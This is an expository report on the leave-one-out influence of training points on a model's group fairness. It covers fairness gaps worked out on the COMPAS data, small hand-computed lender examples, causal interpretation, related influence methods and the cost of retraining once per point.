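# The leave-one-out influence of a training point on a model's fairness, and the cost of computing it

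## Training data, trained models and measures of group fairness

The leave-one-out influence of a training point on fairness is the change in a model's fairness measure after removing that point from the training data and retraining the model. A bank whose credit model turns down younger applicants more often than older ones might want this number for each past loan in its training data, to see which loans widen that gap and by how much. The quantity belongs to two lines of machine-learning research: group fairness, which measures how differently a model treats groups of people, and data attribution, which, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Position*, looks for the training examples most responsible for a chosen behaviour of a trained model. Computing the influence exactly requires a separate training run for each example, so much of the research looks for ways to avoid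 that computation.

### How training turns examples into a model

Most research on algorithmic fairness deals with yes-or-no prediction. The training data consist of $n$ points, each an example $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$. The features $x_i$ describe a case, such as a loan applicant's age, savings and credit history, and the label $y_i$ is the outcome, 1 or 0. The model is a formula with $p$ adjustable numbers, called parameters, which form the vector $\theta$. For a new case $x$, the model returns $h_\theta(x)$, the predicted probability that the label is 1. Comparing this probability with a threshold, often 0.5, gives the decision $\hat{Y}$.

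A loss $\ell(z, \theta)$ measures how badly the model does on one example. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. If that probability is 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and if it is 0.1 the loss is about 2.3, so confident mistakes cost a lot. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all $n$ points:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i, \theta)$$

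Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) start from this formula in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, as does most work on the influence of training points. In logistic regression, the simplest model in common use for the task, $p$ is roughly the number of features, while in a large neural network it can be in the billions. Both kinds of model are usually trained by repeatedly computing the direction in parameter space in which the average loss falls fastest and taking a small step that way.

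Every point has the same weight, $1/n$, in the average loss. Deleting a point removes one term from the sum and usually moves the minimum very little. The formula does not account for groups of people, so if one group supplies most of the training points, parameters that fit that group well and the other group badly can still give a low average loss.

### The sensitive attribute and the evaluation set

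Measuring unequal treatment requires knowing which group each person belongs to. The sensitive attribute $S$ records this, and may be sex, race, or whether a person is over 45. With two groups, $S$ is 0 or 1. A model that isn't given $S$ can still treat the groups unequally, because other features often predict $S$. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) discusses this problem under the name "redundant encodings".

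Measuring fairness also requires a set of people to measure it on. Training has already fitted the model to the labels of the training points, so its behaviour on them is a poor guide to its behaviour on anyone else. Researchers therefore hold some examples back as an evaluation set and measure fairness on those. Sattigeri and colleagues allow for measuring on the training data when nothing else is available, but they got better results with held-out examples. A separate evaluation set is also convenient for leave-one-out influence because it stays the same when a training point is removed, so any change in the measurement comes from the model.

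### Four fairness gaps

A fairness gap, $F$, measures how differently a model treats two groups. A gap of zero means equal treatment by that measure, and a larger gap means a less fair model. Each probability below is a share of people in the evaluation set.

The demographic parity gap compares how often each group gets a positive decision, whatever the true labels:

$$F_{\text{DP}} = \left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0) \right|$$

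Hardt and colleagues make two objections to using the demographic parity gap, the difference in approval rates between groups, as a measure of fairness. First, a lender could bring the gap to zero by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. Second, if repayment rates differ between the groups, even a model that predicts every repayment correctly has a gap above zero.

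Their alternatives use the true label. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between the groups' true positive rates. A group's true positive rate is the share of its members with label 1 (those who would repay) who get the positive decision.

$$F_{\text{EOpp}} = \left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1, Y=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0, Y=1) \right|$$

The equalized odds gap adds the same comparison for the false positive rate, which is the share of people with label 0 who wrongly get a positive decision.

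$$F_{\text{EO}} = \sum_{y=0}^{1} \left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0, Y=y) \right|$$

Sattigeri and colleagues use this version. Others, including the Python library Fairlearn, take the larger of the two differences instead of their sum. Fairlearn's documentation explains this choice in *Common fairness metrics*. Two papers can therefore correctly report different equalized odds gaps for the same model.

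The predictive parity gap turns the question round. Among the people who got a positive decision, how many really had the label 1?

$$F_{\text{PP}} = \left| P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, S=1) - P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, S=0) \right|$$

That share is the positive predictive value, or precision. Healthcare increasingly gives priority to this criterion, according to *FairBED* (2026).

The absolute value matters because a signed difference can fall while the groups move further apart, as when a change to the training data takes it from 0.02 to −0.05. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) follows the usual practice and reports absolute differences. Surve and Pradhan (2024), in *Example-Based Explanations for Random Forests Using Machine Unlearning*, keep the signed difference, which shows which group is worse off, and use its magnitude to measure how biased a model is.

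### One table, four answers

The best-known table of decisions in the field comes from a criminal-justice case. COMPAS is a commercial tool, made by the company Northpointe, that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores for Broward County, Florida, and checked who went on to a new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending and gives these figures:

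| | Low score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, no new arrest | 990 | 805 |
| Black defendants, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 |
| White defendants, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 |
| White defendants, new arrest | 461 | 505 |

Let $\hat{Y}=1$ stand for a higher score and $Y=1$ for a new arrest. The gaps then follow by division.

| Share | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference |
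|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score, among everyone | 2,174 / 3,696 = 0.588 | 854 / 2,454 = 0.348 | 0.240 |
| Higher score, among those with a new arrest | 1,369 / 1,901 = 0.720 | 505 / 966 = 0.523 | 0.197 |
| Higher score, among those without | 805 / 1,795 = 0.448 | 349 / 1,488 = 0.235 | 0.214 |
| New arrest, among those with a higher score | 1,369 / 2,174 = 0.630 | 505 / 854 = 0.591 | 0.038 |

The demographic parity gap is 0.240, the equal opportunity gap is 0.197 and the predictive parity gap is 0.038. The equalized odds gap is 0.411 if the gaps in true and false positive rates are added, or 0.214 if only the larger is used, as in Fairlearn.

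ProPublica pointed to the error rates and concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Both were reading the data correctly, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two findings go together. Write $b$ for a group's base rate, the share of its members whose label is 1. Then, within any group,

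$$\text{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}$$

where FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates and PPV is the positive predictive value. In these data $b$ is 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, which makes the first factor about 1.06 for one group and 0.65 for the other. Now imagine a tool with the same predictive value and the same true positive rate in both groups. Its false positive rate would still be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Unless the tool makes no false positives at all, nothing except equal base rates removes the conflict. Demographic parity runs into similar trouble: if both error rates match and the base rates differ, the group with the higher base rate gets more positive predictions from any tool that predicts better than chance.

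Removing a training point can narrow one fairness gap and widen another, so which points make a model unfair depends on the gap chosen.

The table also depends on which decision is called positive and where the threshold is set. Calling a low score the positive decision is arguably more natural, because defendants hope for a low score. It doesn't change the demographic parity or equalized odds gaps, but it raises the equal opportunity gap from 0.197 to 0.214 and the predictive parity gap from 0.038 to 0.061. With the threshold at 4, black defendants without a new arrest were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to score above it. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, they were three times as likely to have such a score.

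The effect of one changed decision on a gap also depends on the size of the evaluation set. Here, one changed decision moves the demographic parity gap by 0.0003 or 0.0004, depending on the defendant's group. If a group had only 100 people in the evaluation set, one changed decision in that group would move the gap by 0.01. Removing a single training point may well change no decisions, and then none of the four gaps moves.

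### The datasets

Four datasets come up again and again in experiments on fairness and training data.

- Adult holds census records from 1994 for 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, as the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) page describes.
- German Credit, which the same archive distributes as the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), describes 1,000 bank customers by 20 features and classes each as a good or bad credit risk.
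- COMPAS, as a dataset, is ProPublica's collection of Broward County defendants, on which researchers usually train new models of their own to predict reoffending.
- CivilComments grew out of a collection of nearly two million online comments that Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, released for work on detecting toxic text, with notes on 450,000 of them recording which identity groups each comment mentions.

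The first three datasets are used largely out of habit. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed 558 articles on fairness and found Adult in 118, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. They doubt that any of the three is a good general benchmark. In Adult, both accuracy and fairness are very sensitive to the arbitrary $50,000 income threshold. The labels in COMPAS record arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) adds that ProPublica mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data. That error raises the base rates and predictive values in the table above, but it should affect the true and false positive rates much less, because each is calculated only from people with the same outcome.

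Many papers that use German Credit take sex as the sensitive attribute, but the data use the same code for single men and for women who are or have been married. Sex therefore cannot be recovered, as the UCI Machine Learning Repository explains on its page for the corrected version of the data, *South German Credit* (2019). Results that compare the sexes on German Credit deserve little weight. Some of the work on training points uses age instead, which doesn't have this problem.

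### From a gap to the data behind it

A fairness gap shows that a model treats two groups differently, but not which training data led to the difference. Surve and Pradhan give the example of a data scientist who trains a model on the German Credit dataset. The model is about 91% accurate, and it classifies people aged 45 and over as good risks about 10% more often than younger people. Using standard explanation tools, she finds that age, credit history and checking account status strongly affect the predictions, but the tools don't identify which past loans she should inspect.

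Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of explanation in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, the paper that introduced the Gopher system. An explanation by feature ranks the inputs that drive a model's predictions, such as gender or marital status, while an explanation by data identifies the training examples without which the model would have been less biased.

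The Adult dataset shows what an analyst can find by tracing a model's bias to its training records. Pradhan and colleagues point out that the dataset reports household income for married people, and that most of its married people are men. A model trained on these records learns to associate being a married man with high pay, partly because of how the income column was filled in. A ranking of features would put marital status and gender near the top but would not explain why, whereas examining the records can lead the analyst to the income column. Biderman and colleagues compare how well several fields explain what training produces, and write that fairness "is further behind and seems largely uninterested in catching up".

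## What a training point's leave-one-out influence on fairness is

An analyst who suspects the training records needs a number for each of them. The most direct way to get one is to delete a record, train again and see how far the fairness gap moves. Write $\hat{\theta}$ for the parameters after training on all $n$ points, and $\hat{\theta}_{-i}$ for the parameters after the same training without point $i$. The leave-one-out influence of point $i$ on fairness is

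$$D_i = F(\hat{\theta}_{-i}) - F(\hat{\theta})$$

If a model has a gap of 0.25, and retraining it without point $i$ gives a gap of 0.20, then $D_i = -0.05$. Removing a point narrows the gap if $D_i$ is negative and widens it if $D_i$ is positive. *DIVINE* (Bhatt, Chien and colleagues, 2021) subtracts in the same order. In its general formula, $F$ can be any number that depends on the trained parameters. Earlier work had mostly used the loss or the accuracy as $F$, and *DIVINE* proposes a measure of group fairness instead.

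### What has to stay the same

$D_i$ compares two models, so it has a definite value only once the analyst has settled everything else about them.

- **The training procedure.** This covers the type of model, the loss and the optimisation method. Many pipelines also rescale the features or choose a penalty strength from the data, and the analyst has to decide whether to repeat those steps after the deletion. If training involves chance, the analyst must either hold the random choices the same in both runs (fixed-run influence) or average over them (average influence), as a later section explains.
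- **The other training points.** The same record can have a large influence in one training set and none in another.
- **The fairness gap.** Besides the formula, this includes the decision threshold and the choice of which decision is the positive one.
- **The evaluation set.** Bhatt and colleagues allow training, validation or test data. An analyst who measures the gap on the training data must also decide whether the deleted person still counts in it.
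- **An absolute or a signed gap.** The two can disagree about whether a deletion helped.

In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) give a similar warning about influence on individual predictions. The architecture, the training algorithm, the full training set and the random seed can change a point's influence, sometimes considerably.

Both absolute and signed gaps are in use, and the same deletion can raise one while lowering the other. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020), a paper on prediction in health care, defines its gaps as one group's rate minus the other's, without absolute value bars. If a deletion moves such a gap from −0.25 to 0, the signed gap rises by 0.25 even though the groups are now equal, while the absolute gap falls by 0.25. From here on, $F$ is the absolute gap unless stated otherwise.

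Papers also subtract in opposite orders. *On the Cause of Unfairness* (Yao and Liu, 2023) subtracts the value for the model trained on changed data from the original model's value, so its signs are the reverse of those of $D_i$. A reader who combines one paper's ranking with another's sign convention could delete the points that were keeping the gap small.

### Case deletion in regression

Deleting a point and fitting again is a much older idea than algorithmic fairness. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, wanted to find the observations that matter most to a fitted regression, and called refitting without the point "a natural first step". Cook then combined the changes in all $p$ coefficients into one distance:

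$$\frac{(\hat{\beta}_{-i} - \hat{\beta})^\top X^\top X \, (\hat{\beta}_{-i} - \hat{\beta})}{p \, s^2}$$

Here $\hat{\beta}$ contains the fitted coefficients, $X$ is the table of features and $s^2$ is the estimated variance of the errors. Statisticians call this quantity Cook's distance. Cook's symbol for it is also $D_i$, but it is different from the $D_i$ in this report.

In one of Cook's examples, the data relate employment in each year from 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables. The year 1956 fits worst, after allowing for the expected size of its error, but deleting it changes the coefficients little. Deleting 1951 changes them far more, with a distance of 0.61 compared with 0.23 for 1956. Looking for the largest error or the most unusual combination of features would have missed 1951, which Cook notes was the first full year of the Korean War.

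Cook's distance measures how far the coefficients move, so it is never negative and doesn't show whether removing a point makes anything better or worse. The coefficients affect a fairness gap only through the decisions they produce, so they can move a long way without changing it. Cook had partly allowed for this with a version of the distance for analysts who care only about certain combinations of coefficients, such as the prediction for one case.

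Case deletion became a standard part of regression analysis. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace leave-one-out influence in machine learning to Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982), which uses the name "case deletion diagnostics".

### A classifier small enough to retrain by hand

A hypothetical lender scores applicants on a single feature. The training data contain three people who failed to repay, with values 1, 2 and 3, and three who repaid, with values 5, 6 and 10. Training sets the threshold halfway between the two class means, which are 2 and 7, so the lender accepts anyone above 4.5.

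The evaluation set has four people in each group, with values 3, 4, 5.2 and 6 in group A and 2, 4, 4.2 and 5.2 in group B. The lender accepts two people from A and one from B, so the demographic parity gap is $0.50 - 0.25 = 0.25$. Retraining six times, leaving out a different point each time, gives every $D_i$ exactly.

| Point removed | Threshold | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Gap | $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
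| None | 4.5 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | |
| 1 | 4.75 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.75 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.75 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 | −0.25 |

Without the 10, the mean of the repayers drops to 5.5 and the threshold to 3.75. The lender now accepts one more person from A and two more from B, and the gap closes.

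Four of the other five deletions also move the threshold, but it stays between 4.2 and 5.2, where the evaluation set has no applicants, so no decision changes. Removing the 3 comes closest to changing one, because it puts the threshold at 4.25, just above the applicant with 4.2. If that applicant's value had been 4.3, removing the 3 would also have closed the gap, and its $D_i$ would have been −0.25 instead of 0, even with the same training data.

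The gap therefore changes in steps, and the evaluation set determines their size. With $m$ people in each group, each acceptance rate is a multiple of $1/m$, and so are the demographic parity gap and $D_i$. Here the smallest possible non-zero influence is 0.25. The steps are larger for the equal opportunity gap, which counts only people with label 1. The predictive parity gap has no fixed step, because it divides by the number of accepted people, which changes with the model.

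A larger training set makes zeros more common. Removing a point with value $x$ from a class of $k$ points with mean $\bar{x}$ shifts the threshold by

$$\frac{\bar{x} - x}{2(k-1)}$$

For the repayer with value 10, this is $(7-10)/4 = -0.75$. If the class had 3,000 repayers with the same mean, removing one with value 10 would shift the threshold by about −0.0005. A decision would change only if someone in the evaluation set had a value within 0.0005 below the threshold.

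### Two copies of the same point

Now suppose the 10 appears twice in the training data. The mean of the repayers is 7.75, the threshold is 4.875, and the gap is still 0.25. Removing either copy returns the threshold to 4.5 and leaves the gap at 0.25, so each copy has $D_i = 0$. Removing both lowers the threshold to 3.75 and reduces the gap to 0.

The other five points also have zero influence, so all seven training points score zero even though the model has a gap of 0.25. An analyst with only these scores would conclude that the training data had nothing to do with the gap, although deleting two of the points would remove it.

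The same thing can happen without exact copies. In the original data, without the second 10, the points 2 and 3 both have a score of zero. Removing both lowers the mean of the non-repayers to 1 and the threshold to 4, which also closes the gap. A set's group influence is the change in the gap after removing all its points, and the scores of the individual points don't determine it. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related training points often have a combined effect on a prediction much larger than the sum of their separate effects. In a large dataset, most customers resemble many others, which is probably a common reason for small scores.

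$D_i$ can also be 0 even when deleting a point changes decisions. Suppose the threshold had started at 4.1 and a deletion had lowered it to 3.75. The lender would accept one more person from each group, and $D_i$ would be 0.

A score of zero means that removing this one point, and changing nothing else, leaves this gap the same on this evaluation set. The point may still have affected the model or someone's decision, and it may affect the gap in combination with other points.

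### Cause and blame

Writers on the subject use causal language freely. Yao and Liu put "cause of unfairness" in their title, Bhatt and colleagues call points with harmful scores "unfairness-inducing", and Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the field's aim as dividing credit and blame among training points.

A non-zero $D_i$ justifies one causal claim, which is that the gap would have been different without this point and with everything else the same. Lawyers use the same "but-for" test to decide whether an act caused a harm. The evidence for the claim is good because retraining without the point directly measures the effect of deleting it, rather than inferring that effect from a correlation.

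The but-for test is known to miss causes when either of two would have been enough. Suppose two people throw stones at a window at the same moment, and either stone would have broken it. The window would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by the test neither person caused the break. In the same way, removing one copy of the 10 changes nothing while the other remains. A point with zero leave-one-out influence may therefore still have contributed to the result.

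A score of −0.25 also doesn't make the 10 the only cause of the gap in the original data. Removing both the 2 and the 3 would close the gap equally well, and so would changing the training procedure. If the lender had put the threshold halfway between the medians of the two classes, 2 and 6, instead of their means, the threshold would have been 4 and there would have been no gap, even with all six points in place. The lender's decision to use means therefore passes the but-for test, as the 10 does.

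The scores also aren't shares of the gap, because their total need not match its size. In the original data they happen to add up to −0.25, but with the second 10 they add up to zero while the gap stays at 0.25. A later section covers one attempted fix, Shapley values, which average a point's effect over many subsets of the data. The Gopher system computes a "causal responsibility" that applies the but-for idea to groups of points.

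Deleting a point is only one of the changes an analyst could try. Yao and Liu ask how unfair the model would have been if a training sample had come from another group, or had a different label or features. The answers can differ. If the 10 was a typing error for a 7, correcting it gives a threshold of 4 and closes the gap, and the lender keeps the record. If the label was wrong and the person never repaid, moving the point to the other class gives a threshold of 4.75 and leaves the gap at 0.25.

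$D_i$ can't establish blame because it doesn't measure whether a record is faulty. The 10 would have the same score whether it accurately described an excellent customer or a clerk had made it up. Someone has to examine the record and find out where it came from to tell these cases apart, and any blame belongs to the people who collected the data or chose the training procedure. $D_i$ can help decide which records to examine first.

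### Influence on loss

Most research on training points measures influence on loss. For one test example $z$, Hammoudeh and Lowd define the leave-one-out influence of point $i$ as

$$\ell(z, \hat{\theta}_{-i}) - \ell(z, \hat{\theta})$$

The order of subtraction is the same as in $D_i$, and a positive value again means that the point was helping. Every person's error in the evaluation set raises the average loss, but the effect of an extra acceptance on a demographic parity gap depends on the person's group. If group A has the higher acceptance rate, an extra acceptance in A widens the gap by $1/n_A$ and one in B narrows it by $1/n_B$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the group sizes. A point that improves predictions for both groups therefore lowers the loss but can widen or narrow the gap, depending on whose decisions it changes.

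A small change in a prediction can also change the loss without changing the fairness gap. For example, moving a predicted probability from 0.70 to 0.69 changes the loss slightly but doesn't change the decision at a threshold of 0.5. A training point's influence on loss is therefore rarely exactly zero, while its influence on a fairness gap often is.

Bhatt and colleagues built a small example in which the point with the most influence on loss is not the one with the most influence on unfairness. Four training points sit at the corners of a square. The top two have one label and the bottom two the other, while the left two belong to one group and the right two to the other. A fifth point lies far out beyond the top left corner and has the same label as the top row. Logistic regression classifies all five correctly, with no unfairness. The researchers then added a sixth point at the top right,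 with the label of the bottom row. The retrained model classified five of the six correctly, and its unfairness rose to 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. Their measure adds the gaps in true positive and true negative rates, so it equals the equalized odds gap. The distant fifth point had the most influence on loss, although the model classified it correctly, and the added sixth point had the most influence on unfairness.

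This is a constructed case with six points, so it shows only that the rankings can differ. That possibility means a ranking by loss shouldn't be used as a substitute without checking. Sattigeri and colleagues choose which points to drop by estimating each one's influence on the fairness measure.

### Leave-one-out unfairness

Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, also remove training points one at a time, but their similarly named quantity is different from $D_i$. It measures whether one person's presence in the training data changes the decision about another person. Their concern is arbitrariness. If someone's car loan depends on whether a stranger once applied to the same bank, the decision is hard to justify, regardless of which groups the two people belong to.

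For a person with features $x$, they define

$$\text{LUF}(x) = \max_{i,k} \left| P(h_S(x) = k) - P(h_{S \setminus i}(x) = k) \right|$$

where $h_S$ is the model trained on the data $S$, $h_{S \setminus i}$ is the model trained without point $i$, and $k$ runs over the possible decisions. The probabilities come from chance in training. If training involves no chance, the value is 1 when at least one deletion would change the decision about $x$, and 0 otherwise. The sensitive attribute appears nowhere in the formula. In the lender's original data, the three people whose decisions change when the 10 goes have a value of 1, and the other five have a value of 0.

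Black and Fredrikson measured this on five datasets, including German Credit and Adult. They removed 100 points from each, one at a time (50 for a dataset of faces), and retrained a neural network after each removal with the same starting parameters and random seeds. About 7% of people in German Credit and 10% in Adult had their prediction changed by at least one removal. For a model that judges whether two photographs show the same person, the figure was about 77%. Some randomness remained in how that model's training paired faces, but the researchers saw similar behaviour on a smaller dataset without it. The definition takes the worst case over every possible deletion, and they tried only a sample, so the true shares for German Credit and Adult are at least as high as those measured.

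Every removal changed at least one other prediction. In one experiment on the Adult dataset, removing a 39-year-old man with an 11th-grade education who worked in the service industry changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset. One was for a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a bachelor's degree. The model trained with his data predicted with a confidence of 0.87 that she earned more than $50,000, and the model trained without it predicted that she did not.

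How common the problem was depended more on the kind of model than on test accuracy or dataset size, neither of which predicted it. Linear models had far fewer affected people on every dataset except the face dataset, which was too hard for them, and on most datasets the affected predictions all had close to 50% confidence. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand small deliberate changes to its inputs, roughly doubled the share of affected people in most cases. On Adult, the share rose to about 25%.

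These results set a limit on $D_i$ without fixing its value. Let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the shares of each group whose decisions change after a deletion. Neither group's acceptance rate can move by more than its own share, so for demographic parity

$$|D_i| \le c_A + c_B$$

If the 603 changed predictions were 2% of the men and 2% of the women, the gap between the sexes could have moved by up to 0.04, or not at all if the new acceptances and rejections balanced out. When deleting one training point changes hundreds of a neural network's decisions, $D_i$ will seldom be exactly zero on a large evaluation set, but the number of changed decisions doesn't determine its sign.

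Differential privacy can limit both quantities. It guarantees that adding or removing one record barely changes the probabilities of the possible trained models, and smaller values of its two parameters, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, make the guarantee stricter. Black and Fredrikson prove that it keeps leave-one-out unfairness at or below $e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, deleting one training point can't change anyone's chance of acceptance by more than about 0.105. A group's expected acceptance rate is the average of its members' chances, so it can't change by more than that either.

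### The influence of a fairness constraint

Some training procedures try to reduce unfairness by minimising the average loss plus a penalty $\lambda \phi$, where $\phi$ is a smooth (differentiable) surrogate for a fairness gap and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Wang, Wang and Liu (2022) study how each training example affects predictions through this penalty in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*.

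They begin with the change in the model's output $f$ for a target example $j$ after removing training example $i$. To avoid retraining, they approximate the removal by undoing one small step of training on example $i$. If the penalty is an average with one term $\phi_i$ per training example, the change splits in two:

$$f_{-i}(x_j) - f(x_j) \approx \underbrace{\frac{\eta}{n} \, \Theta(x_i, x_j) \, \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial f}}_{\text{through the loss}} + \underbrace{\lambda \, \frac{\eta}{n} \, \Theta(x_i, x_j) \, \frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial f}}_{\text{through the penalty}}$$

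Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The factor $\Theta(x_i, x_j)$ measures how much a training step that changes the output for example $i$ also changes the output for example $j$. For their version of the demographic parity penalty, $\partial \phi_i / \partial f$ is +1 if example $i$ belongs to the group with the higher scores and −1 if it belongs to the other group. The penalty's part of the formula does not depend directly on the label of example $i$.

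Wang and colleagues then give each training example a fairness score by adding up the penalty's part over all targets, weighting each target by its own role in the penalty. The score omits the example's effect on fairness through the ordinary loss, which $D_i$ includes. When $\lambda = 0$, there is no penalty and every example's score is zero, yet the model may be very unfair and individual points may have a large $D_i$.

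In their experiments, Wang and colleagues removed the examples whose scores were closest to zero, often most of the training set, and then trained with the penalty on what remained. Someone working with $D_i$ would instead start by removing the points with the most negative values. On Adult, the difference in acceptance rates between men and women fell by a wide margin once less than 40% of the data remained, but it was high again below 10%. They judged that keeping 20% to 40% gave the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The method also reduced unfairness on photographs of faces and on online comments, though on the comments the model no longer made informative predictions with less than 20% of the data. These experiments test a way to choose a smaller training set, not whether the score of any single example matches the effect of removing it.

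### Scores for features

Researchers use the name "fairness influence function" for different quantities. Wang and colleagues use it for their penalty-based score, Yao and Liu use it for the effect of changing a training sample, and others use it for scores that divide a model's unfairness among its input features. Bhatt and colleagues describe two earlier methods of scoring features. Datta and colleagues measure how removing a feature affects a model's fairness, and Lundberg splits the demographic parity difference into a contribution from each feature. Bhatt and colleagues present their own work as the counterpart for training points.

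A feature score applies to a column of the data table, while $D_i$ applies to a row. For a model trained on Adult, marital status has one score covering everyone, while each person's record has its own $D_i$. The lender in the small example uses only one feature, so any method that divides the gap among features must assign all 0.25 to it. That attribution is correct, but it gives the lender no reason to look at the 10 before the 3.

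## Why retraining once per training point is expensive

Retraining the small lender's model means recalculating two averages, so anyone can work out all six influences with a pencil. The same procedure works for any model and any fairness gap:

1. Settle the training procedure, the fairness gap and the evaluation set.
2. Train a model on all $n$ points and measure its gap, $F(\hat{\theta})$.
3. Delete point $i$, train again from the beginning, and measure the new gap, $F(\hat{\theta}_{-i})$, on the same evaluation set.
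4. Subtract the gap in step 2 from the gap in step 3 to get $D_i$.
5. Put point $i$ back and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next point, until every point has a score.

Every comparison reuses the model from step 2, so the total is $n+1$ training runs and $n+1$ measurements of the gap. Hammoudeh and Lowd calculate that if one run takes $T$ steps, the time is of order $nT$. The measurements usually add little time, because each needs only one prediction per person in the evaluation set, while training a neural network takes many passes through the whole training set.

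Step 3 needs some care when the model is trained in small batches, because filling the gap left by a deleted example would shift later examples into different batches. The experiments in *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on data attribution for language models, left the gap unfilled, so the deleted example's batch had seven examples instead of eight and every other batch stayed the same.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, describe training and evaluation together as a function that takes one weight per training point and returns a measurement of the trained model. Deleting a point sets its weight to zero. In linear regression this function has a formula, but for most models the only general way to find its exact value at new weights is to train again, so an analyst who needs exact values generally can't skip any of the runs.

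Still, $n+1$ runs is a modest number by the standards of theoretical computer science. $D_i$ compares whatever parameters the chosen training procedure returns, so computing it takes a fixed number of runs of that procedure. Hammoudeh and Lowd mention that finding one point's exact effect on a neural network can be NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case, but that result concerns finding the parameters with the lowest possible loss.

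### How the cost grows with the data

The order $nT$ hides some of the growth, because a larger training set usually makes each run longer too. Suppose training goes through the data $E$ times. The full run processes $En$ examples and each of the $n$ deletion runs processes $E(n-1)$, which gives a total of

$$En + nE(n-1) = En^2$$

Doubling the data quadruples the work. Going from 1,000 points, the size of the German Credit dataset, to 48,000, roughly the size of Adult, multiplies the work by 2,304.

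The computation grows even faster for language models, because developers tend to enlarge the model along with the data. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix sources of training text, lists the computing time for models of several sizes in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor). A model with 30 million parameters took 0.2 GPU-hours to train on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while one with 4 billion parameters took 1,700 GPU-hours on 80 billion tokens. The larger model used 80 times the text and 8,500 times the computation. If the number of documents grew in step with the text, scoring every document by retraining without it would take 680,000 times as much computation.

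### What the run times add up to

One second per run is a reasonable assumption for a small model trained on tabular data, though the actual time depends on the software and the machine. At that speed, 48,000 deletions take about 13 hours, so an analyst could start the job in the evening and have exact scores the next day.

Neural networks take longer to train. The image dataset CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, gives an idea of the best case because researchers have competed for years to train on it quickly. It has no groups of people to compare, however. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) set a speed record with the time in its title and also gives times for higher accuracy.

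| Training points | Time per run | Where the time comes from | Total, one run at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 second | Assumption | 17 minutes |
| 48,000 | 1 second | Assumption | 13 hours |
| 50,000 | 3.29 seconds | Jordan, 94% accuracy | 46 hours |
| 50,000 | 10.4 seconds | Jordan, 95% accuracy | 6 days |
| 50,000 | 46.3 seconds | Jordan, 96% accuracy | 27 days |
| 50,000 | 5 minutes | Jordan's figure for a standard run | 174 days |
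| 50,000 | 10 minutes | Assumption | 347 days |

The record has fallen since. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* gives a time of 1.828 seconds for 94% accuracy, which would bring the total down to 25 hours. Few analysts will have a training program tuned this heavily for one dataset, so the five-minute and ten-minute rows are probably closer to ordinary practice. Every total in the table is also for only one run per deletion, but randomness in training can make many repeats necessary, as the next section explains.

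On a dataset as small as CIFAR-10, 5,000 leave-one-out runs at Jordan's speed take less than five hours if none are repeated. Papers on data attribution still tend to dismiss leave-one-out retraining as impractical. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) calls thousands of such runs "computationally prohibitive", which seems too strong for CIFAR-10 without repeats, and tests its method on that dataset by retraining on random subsets instead. Jordan also mentions a 2022 data attribution study by Ilyas and colleagues that used 3 million trained networks. At the 34 seconds Jordan gives for each training run of that kind, one GPU would need more than three years.

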